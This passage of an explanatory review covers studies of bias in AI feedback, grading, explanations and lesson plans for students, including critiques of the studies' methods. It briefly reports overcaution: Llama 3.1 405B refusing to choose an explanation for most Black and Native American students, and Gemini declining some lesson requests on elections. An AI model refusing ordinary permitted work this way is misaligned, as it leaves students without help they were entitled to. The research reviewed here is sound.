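| Hispanic | 1.71% | +2.01 | +0.31 (White) |
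| Asian | 2.45% | +1.44 | +0.32 (White) |
| Female | 6.08% | +0.58 | −0.35 (male) |
| Unmotivated | 5.80% | +4.26 | +0.96 (motivated) |

For Black students, the concentration nearly tripled, from about one word in 100 to about three. For girls it rose by less than a tenth, so although the affectionate remarks are striking, the overall vocabulary hardly changed. Describing a student as White also slightly raised the concentration of words from the other racial groups' lists, which suggests that any mention of race leads to some talk about identity.

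The words used for low achievers were also common when the prompt said nothing about the student. Tan told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that the models' ordinary feedback is rather discouraging and focused on corrections. Calling a student a high achiever therefore changed the comments more than calling one a low achiever did.

The method itself produces part of each increase, because the researchers chose words that were more common in the comments for a group and then measured their concentration in the same comments. They could have avoided this by choosing the words from the comments on half of the essays and measuring them in the comments on the other half. With so many comments, most of each increase would probably have remained.

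The researchers also ran three checks:

- **Sample size.** With 300 essays, about 90% of the top 20 words were already significant on average. The figure reached 100% with all 600, but this adds little, because the final lists contain only significant words.
- **Assignment.** When the researchers analysed the two assignments separately, the lists for needs and motivation shared 63% to 72% of their words. The lists for race and gender shared only 24% to 38%. Many of the other words were near-synonyms, but the topic clearly matters, since a letter about community service invites words like "responsibility" more than an essay about Mars does.
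- **Names.** The researchers replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Names associated with Black people raised the concentration of words from the Black list, but overall the effects were smaller and less consistent.

The test with names avoids the circularity because the researchers applied the existing lists to new comments. It is also closer to ordinary use, since a teacher is more likely to paste in an essay with a name on it than to state the student's race. The table's figures therefore probably overstate the differences students encounter when a model has only their name. They are more relevant to software connected to school records, which may contain a student's race, language status and past results.

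### When is a difference helpful?

The main objection is that personalisation means adapting to the student. The prompt asked for comments that suit the student's needs and gave the model one fact about the student. A model that wrote the same comments for everyone would have ignored part of the request. The researchers partly accept this, saying that adapting may be better than treating every student alike, as long as the teaching approach is explicit and someone is accountable for it.

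The objection is strongest for learning disabilities, because some students may need shorter sentences and step-by-step advice. But "learning disability" covers many conditions, and a student with dyscalculia, which affects arithmetic, may have no trouble with long sentences. Corrections can also help English learners, but the essay already shows which mistakes the student makes, and an English learner still has to learn to support an argument.

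Race and gender are different because they don't show what help a student needs with writing. Some educators defend acknowledging a student's culture because it can increase engagement, and a Black student may welcome an invitation to write about personal experience. But the model has no information about whether a particular student would, and the invitation is a poor substitute for advice about missing evidence. Tanya Baker, director of the nonprofit National Writing Project, told The Hechinger Report she worried that Black and Hispanic students might not be pushed to learn to write better.

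A teacher can avoid much of the guesswork by describing what a student needs. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) gives the example of Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who uses an AI writing coach. Sacurom might tell it that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should work towards four or five, without mentioning the student's background. Sacurom would also never use motivation to gauge writing ability, because motivation changes with the task.

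*Marked Pedagogies* did not measure what students learn from the comments, so it doesn't show whether the differences harm them. An experiment could test this by randomly giving English learners either the standard or the adapted comments on their drafts. Raters who didn't know which comments each student had received would score language and argument separately, first in the revised drafts and then in a new essay written without help some weeks later. The adapted comments would be a useful accommodation if they improved the students' language without holding back their arguments, but they would limit what students learn if the arguments suffered. The same experiment with Black students would show whether the extra praise leads them to revise more or less.

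Teachers have long had a similar dispute about how to teach mathematics. *ChatGPT's Pedagogical Approach and the Potential for Hidden Curriculum* (Rubel and Goidel, 2026) recounts that supporters of direct instruction, in which the teacher demonstrates and students practise, consider it especially effective for struggling students. Critics object that it teaches marginalised students to follow rules while privileged students learn to reason. People could interpret simplified comments on an essay in the same two ways.

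### Gender and newer models

Du and her co-authors tested six models on 600 other essays: GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller DeepSeek model based on Qwen, and Llama 3 8B. The prompt said the writer was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. The researchers converted each set of comments into an embedding and compared the distances between the comments for different writers with the distances between random regroupings of the same comments.

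Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two DeepSeek models showed no difference between John and Emily. The effect sizes for the other models were 0.20 for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 1.19 for Llama 3 8B, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. As a check, the researchers submitted 300 essays twice without changing anything and found almost no effect.

These distances are hard to interpret because, as with stories, different names and pronouns can move the embeddings apart even if the advice is identical. The prompts also changed the type of school when they changed the gender.

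In a second experiment, the researchers left the writer's gender out of the prompt and swapped gendered words in the essay, for example changing a woman who is late for work to a man. Changing male words to female ones shifted the comments in all six models, with effect sizes of 0.26 to 0.29. Changing female words to male ones had no measurable effect. The experiment is only indirect evidence about how models treat girls and boys, because it varied the gender of the people in the essay rather than the gender of the writer.

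The researchers also read some of the comments and found phrases like "you could explore" more often with male cues and phrases like "you must" more often with female ones. In *Marked Pedagogies*, however, "consider" and "may" were more common in comments for girls. The two studies show that gender can change feedback, but not that models are consistently more controlling towards girls.

### Explanations for different students

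A tutor also has to decide how difficult an explanation should be. Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, tested this with 27 characteristics, such as "low-income", "Hispanic" and "neurodivergent". They used nine models, mainly GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. In one task, the model chose among three or five explanations of the same subject at different levels. In the other, it wrote an explanation, and the researchers estimated the text's US grade level by averaging the scores from three readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length.

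The same model could give opposite results when choosing texts and when writing them. When GPT-4o chose among short news articles, it gave female students easier texts than male students, but gave physically disabled and neurodivergent students harder texts than other students. The explanations it wrote for disabled students, however, were simpler. All three main models also followed common stereotypes about income and national origin when they wrote. Testing how a model selects material therefore doesn't predict how the model will write material.

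To compare groups of characteristics, the researchers first standardised each result:

Z = (average level for one characteristic − average for its group) / standard deviation within the group

The group might be all the income levels. The first bias score is the average absolute value of Z, and the second is the gap between the highest and lowest Z. By these scores, bias was highest for income and disability and lowest for race and gender.

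This ranking is doubtful because the formula can hide the size of a difference. Suppose a model writes at grades 10, 11 and 12 for students with low, middle and high incomes. The Z values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If it wrote at grades 6, 11 and 16 instead, the Z values would be the same, although the gap would be five times as large. The direction of each difference is more informative than the scores.

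The content of the explanations also changed. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student with an example of trading apples for oranges, but mentioned international business and investments to a high-income student. All the models often answered Hispanic students in Spanish, although the prompt was in English. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation in more than 90% of cases for Black and Native American students, but in fewer than 20% for any other group. The refusals may come from training meant to prevent discrimination, but they leave students with no explanation, which is worse than getting one at the wrong level.

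The prompts called for an explanation suited to the student's experience and prior knowledge but included no information about either, so the models had only a label to go on. A real tutor would soon have test results and earlier answers, which could correct a bad first guess.

### Scores and the type of school

Warr, Oster and Isaac (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT 3.5 score identical pieces of student writing with different descriptions of the writer. Scores were higher when the prompt mentioned race than when it didn't, but they did not differ significantly between Black and White students. According to Rubel and Goidel's account of the study, the model gave higher scores to a student from an "elite, private school" than to one from an "inner-city public school".

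Warr and her co-authors call this implicit racial bias, because "inner-city" is often an indirect way of referring to Black students. But the phrase also refers to poverty, and "elite" suggests that the school selects its students. The experiment shows that irrelevant information affected ChatGPT 3.5's scoring, but not how much of the effect was about race. In *Racist or just biased?*, Mishra (2024) discusses a similar test comparing students who like rap with students who like classical music, and admits that interpreting the result as racism may partly reflect confirmation bias.

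The differences were also more likely when the description changed within a single chat. This resembles the finding that side-by-side comparison can increase dialect bias. A teacher can therefore start a new chat for each essay as a precaution.

A student's background should matter less in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, presented at a conference in April 2026, tested eight older models on two versions of a student's work with the same calculations and mistakes. One version mentioned Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, while the other mentioned Dollar General (a discount store), a pickup truck and quinceañeras (Latin American celebrations of a girl's fifteenth birthday). Each model graded each version 30 times, and the correct score was 67%.

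Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the second version 10.2 points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it 2.1 points lower. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. The other five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, gave both versions full marks every time, although a third of the answers were wrong. They showed no bias only because they didn't notice the mistakes. The 30 repetitions measure how consistently a model treats one pair of examples, so more pairs are needed to find out whether the bias is general. Because quinceañeras suggest ethnicity as well as income, the results can't separate their effects.

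### Second-language writers and dialect

An essay can reveal a student's background even without a description of the student. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B on 480 essays with human scores, then used it to score 12,100 other essays from TOEFL, an English test for people with other first languages. These comprised 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages, and human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band.

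The model chose the same band as the raters for 77.8% of the essays. But within each band, it gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 5, speakers of the European languages scored 0.21 points higher in the low band and about 0.3 points higher in the medium and high bands. Among essays that the raters had placed in the high band, the model rated 48% of those by Japanese speakers as medium, compared with 14% of those by German speakers.

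The model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Korean speakers had written 56 of the training essays and Spanish speakers 52, so the amount of training data does not explain the gap.

Gayed gives two possible explanations for the gap. The model may penalise features typical of East Asian writers but irrelevant to quality. Or the European writers may have written better essays within each band, since each band spans a range of scores (2.5 to 3.5 for the medium band). The second explanation must account for at least some of the gap. The raters placed 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of the Japanese speakers', and a group that does better overall will usually have more essays near the top of each band. Comparing essays with the same original half-point score would show how much of the gap remains, but the public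 collection contains only the bands.

In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan (2026) found that scoring programs built on two older models, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, marked down highly proficient second-language writers, apparently because the programs treated small grammatical errors as signs of a weak essay. Training the programs on matched pairs of essays reduced this bias by 39.9% and made the scores more accurate overall.

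Dialect creates a further difficulty because a marking scheme may legitimately require standard English. A fair test would present the same argument in standard and African American English and score the argument and the language separately. The model would be applying the scheme if only the language score fell, but penalising the dialect twice if the argument score fell too. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) use a similar design, with 180 student answers that vary in writing style while the content stays equally correct.

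### Are human teachers any fairer?

*Marked Pedagogies* summarises earlier research that found similar patterns in teachers. Teachers, especially White teachers, tend to praise minority students too much and avoid substantial criticism for fear of appearing racist. Some read girls' work with lower expectations, particularly in mathematics, and many expect less of English learners and students with learning disabilities.

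Tan thinks the models learned these habits from human writing. Alternatively, developers may have trained the models to be tactful about race, which could produce the same mixture of praise and mild criticism. The study tested neither explanation.

Research shows that teachers often fail to ignore irrelevant facts about a student, such as a Spanish-sounding name, and three of the six models that Du and her co-authors tested gave similar feedback whatever the student's stated gender. The evidence therefore doesn't support as clear a contrast as Sparks suggests, in which a teacher can ignore such facts but a model treats everything in the prompt as relevant.

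The similarity between teachers and models also doesn't show which are more biased, because the studies used different essays and measures. A direct comparison would require teachers and models to comment on the same essays with the same descriptions, and coders to judge the comments without knowing who wrote them. Even if the average bias were equal, the consequences could differ, because a student has many teachers with different habits, while a single model could give the same kind of feedback in every class and every year.

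### Products sold to schools

The newest models in these feedback studies, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the results may not hold for 2026 models. Sparks notes that products such as MagicSchool and SchoolAI commonly use models like those in *Marked Pedagogies*. But these products add their own instructions, which could reduce or increase the differences.

Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families and schools, asked MagicSchool and Google's Gemini for advice about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. It ran the same prompt 50 times with names associated with White students and 50 times with names associated with Black students. The tools tended to suggest calming strategies for Annie and "immediate" responses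 for Lakeesha, according to Education Week (2025). Privacy International, in a piece with the same title as Chalkbeat's, notes that the companies said they could not reproduce the findings. Companies can change their products at any time, so outsiders need the full prompts and answers to settle such a dispute.

Vendors usually advertise accuracy instead. The maker of CoGrader, a grading tool, announced in November 2026 that its scores were within one point of the official ones for 98.3% of 1,764 answers from a Texas state test, according to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026). A figure like this can't rule out bias. Gayed's model was within one band of the human raters for 99.98% of the essays and still scored East Asian writers lower than European ones in every band. To check for bias, schools would need the average difference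 between the official and automatic scores for each group of students.

American schools also lost some official advice on the subject in December 2026, when the Trump administration withdrew more than 100 Education Department guidance documents, including one from the Biden administration about AI bias (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*).

Tan recommends that teachers review AI feedback before students receive it, although this slows the feedback down somewhat. A teacher can catch a patronising remark this way, but not a pattern that appears only across hundreds of essays. To find such patterns, a vendor or school district can submit the same essays with different student records and compare the comments.

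## Lesson plans and other teaching material

In an autumn 2024 survey of US educators, 38% of teachers said they already used AI to plan lessons (Education Week, 2025). The bias in a lesson plan may lie mainly in what it leaves out, which students new to the subject are unlikely to notice.

### Coding lesson plans by hand

Word counts are of limited use here because a plan can mention "civil rights" without teaching anything about them. Researchers therefore read the plans and sort their contents into categories, a method called content analysis. They first choose a unit, such as a whole plan or a single activity. Then they write a coding scheme, which defines the categories and explains how to decide between them. Ideally, at least two people code the same units independently, and the researchers report how often the two agree. The researchers then count the units in each category.

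One widely used scheme comes from the education scholar James Banks, who distinguished four levels at which a lesson can include multicultural content. This table applies them to an invented lesson on the Space Race:

| Level | What the lesson does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Mentions individuals or holidays | The teacher names Katherine Johnson, a Black mathematician at NASA |
| Additive | Adds a topic but keeps the usual account | The class reads about NASA's Black women mathematicians, then returns to the superpowers |
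| Transformation | Presents events as different groups experienced them | Students compare how NASA's leaders and its Black employees saw the space programme |
| Social action | Has students act on a problem | Students find out who takes advanced science at their school and propose changes to the principal |

Bloom's taxonomy, first published in 1956 and revised in 2001, sorts tasks by the thinking they require. Its lower levels are remembering, understanding and applying, and its higher levels are analysing, evaluating and creating. Students who only memorise the usual account of an event have little chance to question it, so a task's level is relevant to bias even though the taxonomy doesn't measure bias.

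### Civics lessons for Massachusetts

In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) applied both schemes to plans for the 53 standards in Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics curriculum. They first asked ten local history teachers how they would prompt a chatbot. Because most wrote short, general requests, the researchers used two short prompts per standard, one for a lesson plan and one for a "highly interactive" plan. They gave these to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft Copilot in August 2024. Gemini declined some requests, including those about elections, which left 310 plans with 2,230 activities.

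| Level | Example from the plans | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Listen to a presentation on elections | 1,010 (45%) |
| Understand | Write a short reflection on checks and balances | 462 (21%) |
| Apply | Play an assigned role in a mock protest | 545 (24%) |
| Analyse | Examine political cartoons | 85 (4%) |
| Evaluate | Judge from original documents how far Native Americans influenced the US government | 31 (1%) |
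| Create | Invent a conflict between federal and state constitutional protections | 98 (4%) |

About 90% of the activities were at the three lower levels. The researchers didn't rely on the chatbots' own verbs, because many activities told students to "analyze" something they only had to explain. Asking for a highly interactive lesson changed little. In Gemini's plans, the request reduced the share of activities at the lowest level from 61% to 43%, but the share at the highest level also fell, from 9% to 8%.

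The 90% is a share of activities, not plans. Each plan had about seven activities, and there were roughly two higher-level activities for every three plans. Higher-level activities made up 17% of Gemini's total, compared with about 7% of ChatGPT's and 6% of Copilot's. Much of Gemini's lead came from optional extension work, where it often listed several tasks under one heading. The researchers coded each heading only by its most demanding task, which favoured Gemini. Only 9% of Gemini's in-class activities were at the higher levels.

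Only 144 activities, or about 6%, included specific multicultural content. The paper's table breaks down 142 of them:

| Banks level | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | 65 | 33 | 39 |
| Transformation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Social action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A typical additive activity had groups of students study different protests, such as the 1963 March on Washington and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. The plan gave no guidance on how the people involved saw these events.

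The 6% figure doesn't show how many lessons had any such content. The share of plans with some could be anywhere from about 6%, if the 144 activities filled whole plans, to 46%, if each was in a different plan. The right amount also depends on the topic. Trust and her co-authors listed six standards where multicultural content clearly fits, such as the role of protest in a democracy, and these make up 11% of the curriculum. A breakdown by standard would show whether the content was missing where one would most expect it.

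The coding is hard to assess because the four researchers don't report how often they disagreed. They coded the first 12 plans together, then two coded the full set while the other two checked the codes, and they discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. Checking is also a weaker test than independent coding, because the checker already knows the first coder's answer.

The coding of the only transformation activity is questionable. The activity asked students to "consider potential future directions for civil rights activism and policy". It doesn't present any group's experience, and under the researchers' rule, a general mention of civil rights should not have counted at all. Removing the activity would barely change the totals, but its coding shows that the categories leave room for judgement.

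### What a comparison with teachers would add

The study includes no human-written plans for the same standards, so it can't show that chatbots produce less demanding or less diverse lessons than teachers do, or that a teacher who starts using a chatbot will teach less about women or Black Americans. Even a good lesson needs some recall, and nobody has established what share of activities should be at the higher levels.

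Trust and her co-authors cite research which found that civics lessons on Teachers Pay Teachers, a website where teachers sell materials to each other, also emphasised patriotic symbols and ignored marginalised groups. This suggests that the chatbots' omissions are not unusual, but the earlier research used different lessons and methods, so the amounts omitted can't be compared. Textbooks are not a neutral standard either, since *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026) cites research that found cultural bias in the names, pictures, gender roles and activities of characters in mathematics textbooks.

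Some faults in a lesson plan are clear without comparing it to one written by a teacher. For example, ChatGPT wrote a plan for a standard on equal protection by race, gender and disability, but didn't mention the Americans with Disabilities Act or any disability rights activist. The plan therefore fails to meet the standard it was supposed to teach.

Studies that do include human-written lessons have mostly compared quality. In Kessner and Kaka's *Can ChatGPT Make Quality Social Studies Lesson Plans?*, ten specialists rated plans by AI and by trainee teachers without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI plans' organisation and design. A well-organised plan can still omit a group, so this result doesn't contradict the civics study.

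In *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025), two lesson designers compared generated lessons with their own and reported no biased or offensive content. But people who read one lesson at a time can easily miss a pattern of omissions. A better test would mix teachers' plans for the Massachusetts standards with the generated ones and have independent coders apply Banks's levels to all of them, again without knowing which plans were generated.

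### Asking for a more diverse lesson

Short prompts may explain some of the gaps in the civics plans. In *Whose Histories Will a GenAI Tool Generate?*, Maloy, Gattupalli and Trust (2025) tried two ways to get more diverse lessons on the Space Race from GPT-4. They either put Banks's levels in the prompt or supplied materials that teachers had collected on a public website, including original documents and diverse content.

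Both methods added the history of African Americans and women, but mainly at the lower Banks levels. The content began to expand further when the researchers included established teaching frameworks, such as Bloom's taxonomy, in the prompts.

The two methods test different things. If a prompt that only describes Banks's levels produces a lesson on Black mathematicians, the model already had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it by default. If the teacher supplies the material instead, the model may only be summarising it. Both methods also require the teacher to know that something is missing, so the teachers who most need help are the least likely to ask for it.

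Lessons written by language models need checking even when the prompt explicitly asks for a critical approach. Clark and van Kessel (2024), in *I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords*, asked ChatGPT, Bing and Bard for critical lessons on Martin Luther King, the removal of Native Americans from their land, and climate change. They concluded that such lessons can give teachers new ideas and sources, but warned that teachers who use them uncritically could repeat misleading accounts.

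### "Successful" and "struggling" schools

Details that a teacher adds to a prompt can also change a lesson in ways the teacher didn't intend. In December 2024, Rubel and Goidel had GPT-4 Turbo write probability units for eighth-graders. One prompt gave no information about the school. Another described a successful school with high mathematics scores, where all graduates went on to four-year colleges. The third described a struggling school with low scores, where most graduates did not. All three prompts described the students as working at grade level.

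The researchers ran each prompt three times and got nine units of five lessons, or 45 plans. They then collected the 368 verbs that told the teacher what to do and sorted them into five categories:

| Teacher's action | No description | "Successful" | "Struggling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show or explain | 69 (58%) | 51 (47%) | 61 (43%) |
| Discuss or elicit ideas | 40 (34%) | 31 (29%) | 39 (28%) |
| Monitor, support or assess | 6 (5%) | 19 (18%) | 25 (18%) |
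| Manage the class | 4 (3%) | 6 (6%) | 5 (4%) |
| Attend to emotions | 0 (0%) | 1 (1%) | 11 (8%) |

Explaining was more common than discussing in all three conditions, so the lessons favoured direct instruction over dialogic instruction, in which students compare methods and justify their reasoning. The ratio of explaining to discussing was slightly lower for the struggling school (1.6) than for the school without a description (1.7), so the struggling school did not get more direct instruction.

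The clearest difference was in emotional support. The units had teachers at the struggling school celebrate progress and build a supportive atmosphere, while the only comparable verb for teachers at the successful school was "challenge". Two of the three units for the successful school also included advanced topics, such as formal set notation, that appeared in none of the other units. The successful school's lessons had students investigate probability with interactive simulations, while the struggling school's lessons used technology mostly for presentations and review games. Rubel and Goidel are concerned that the model treated encouragement and difficult mathematics as suitable for different students.

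A chi-squared test on the whole table gave a p-value below 0.001, but much of this result comes from the lessons without a description. Comparing only the two kinds of school gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the overall difference between them could easily be due to chance. The difference in emotional support is larger than chance would usually produce, but the researchers had not predicted it, and all 11 verbs come from just three units. Verbs from the same unit are not independent, so these calculations overstate the certainty.

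The coding seems fairly reliable. A second coder independently classified 176 of the verbs and agreed with the first on 86% of them, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.78 given how common each category was.

The difference is harder to interpret. Rubel and Goidel consider "struggling" and "successful" to be indirect references to race and class, but the prompts also gave test scores and college attendance. A teacher might reasonably check understanding more often at a school with low scores, though low scores wouldn't justify leaving out advanced topics for students at grade level. The researchers also point out that "struggling" is a negative word and "successful" a positive one, which may affect the tone of a model's text regardless of who attends the school. A further test could give only the scores, or replace them with the neighbourhood's average income.

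### Counting cultures in educational answers

Another approach is to count the references a model makes to different cultures when it explains a subject. In *Toward Inclusive Educational AI*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) put 47 questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The questions covered mathematics, economics, design, laboratory work, optimisation, politics, ethics, and philosophy and history. GPT-4o then extracted the cultural references from each answer and assigned them to eight categories: Western, Eastern, Islamic, African, Latin American, Indigenous, South Asian and "Others".

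The researchers calculated each category's share of the references and measured how even the shares were using normalized entropy, as Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did for countries. A score of 100% means that each of the eight categories has an equal share of 12.5%. They also tested two ways of raising the score. One was a set of instructions based on multiplexity, a framework rooted in Islamic thought that values several sources of knowledge, including reason, intuition and revelation. The other was a multi-agent system in which copies of GPT-4o wrote answers from different cultural perspectives and another copy combined them.

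| Model | Question alone | With instructions | Multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 28% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 24% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 13% | Not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 11% | Not tested |

Western references were by far the most common in the original answers. If one applies the formula to all the references together, GPT-4o's score of 2% means that more than 99% of them were in a single category. The paper's headline increase, from 3.25% to 98%, compares an average of four models with a result for GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o's own score rose from 2% to 98%.

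That increase is almost guaranteed, because a text that combines one contribution per culture will give each culture a nearly equal share, regardless of the contributions' quality. The score doesn't measure whether a reference is accurate or helps to answer the question. The "Islamic Agent" was instructed to refer to the Quran, the Hadith and scholars like Al-Ghazali in ethical discussions. Such rules can produce the same few references in every answer, much as templated localization puts cricket and samosas in every Indian story.

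Equal shares are also a doubtful standard for these categories, which mix regions with a religion. The historian Ibn Khaldun fits two of them because he was both Muslim and North African. Many school exercises need no cultural reference at all. *Investigating Bias* (Mahran and Simbeck, 2025), a study of generated mathematics problems, gives examples such as converting 4,289 millilitres to litres. But an answer about the history of mathematics would be seriously incomplete with only Western references. Reporting the scores separately by subject would make them more useful.

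The researchers don't report comparing GPT-4o's labels with human ones. They also used GPT-4o to rate the tone towards each culture, and found that the multi-agent system made mostly positive references and no negative ones. They treat a neutral tone as a possible sign that a model doesn't value a culture, but a neutral description is often appropriate in teaching material.

### Moral stories and curricula outside the United States

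*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies on the risks of language models in education, describes an experiment with moral stories for Chinese students of English. Zheng and Stewart (2024) wanted the stories to follow Confucian ethics. They had ChatGPT explain the relevant moral concepts, then write stories based on them. They used prompts in both English and Mandarin and revised the results repeatedly.

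Zheng and Stewart then used appraisal analysis to examine the stories' judgments of people and their conduct. ChatGPT often brought in Western assumptions that distorted the Confucian concepts, even though the prompts had explicitly specified the values. The stories' portrayals of authority and gender were also problematic, and some characters' names didn't suit the culture. These results suggest that a model can explain a moral tradition and still fail to build a story on it.

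The review doesn't report how many stories had these faults, so we don't know how common they were. Confucian ethics is also only one possible standard for Chinese students, whose families hold a range of views. A story that departs from it may be culturally wrong or just reflect modern life in China. Readers from different parts of the country could help distinguish the two, as readers in India did for stories about their own regions.

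Generated material must also fit the local curriculum. Delikoura and her co-authors describe a test in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, had to match texts to official learning objectives. It did well with the American Common Core standards and less well with England's curriculum, and showed no measurable alignment with the curricula of Ireland, South Korea or the Indian state of Maharashtra. The test measured recognition rather than lesson writing, but teachers in those last three places would still have had good reason to check the model's lessons closely.

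Researchers have begun to compare moral stories written by models with those written by people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing English language learning through moral dilemmas*, used both kinds with 120 university students learning English, but they measured speaking, storytelling and self-control rather than cultural content. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares the morals that models and people write for stories in 14 combinations of language and culture. An appraisal analysis of human and generated stories on the same theme would show whether the Western assumptions that Zheng and Stewart found are specific to ChatGPT or also common in the textbooks students already use.
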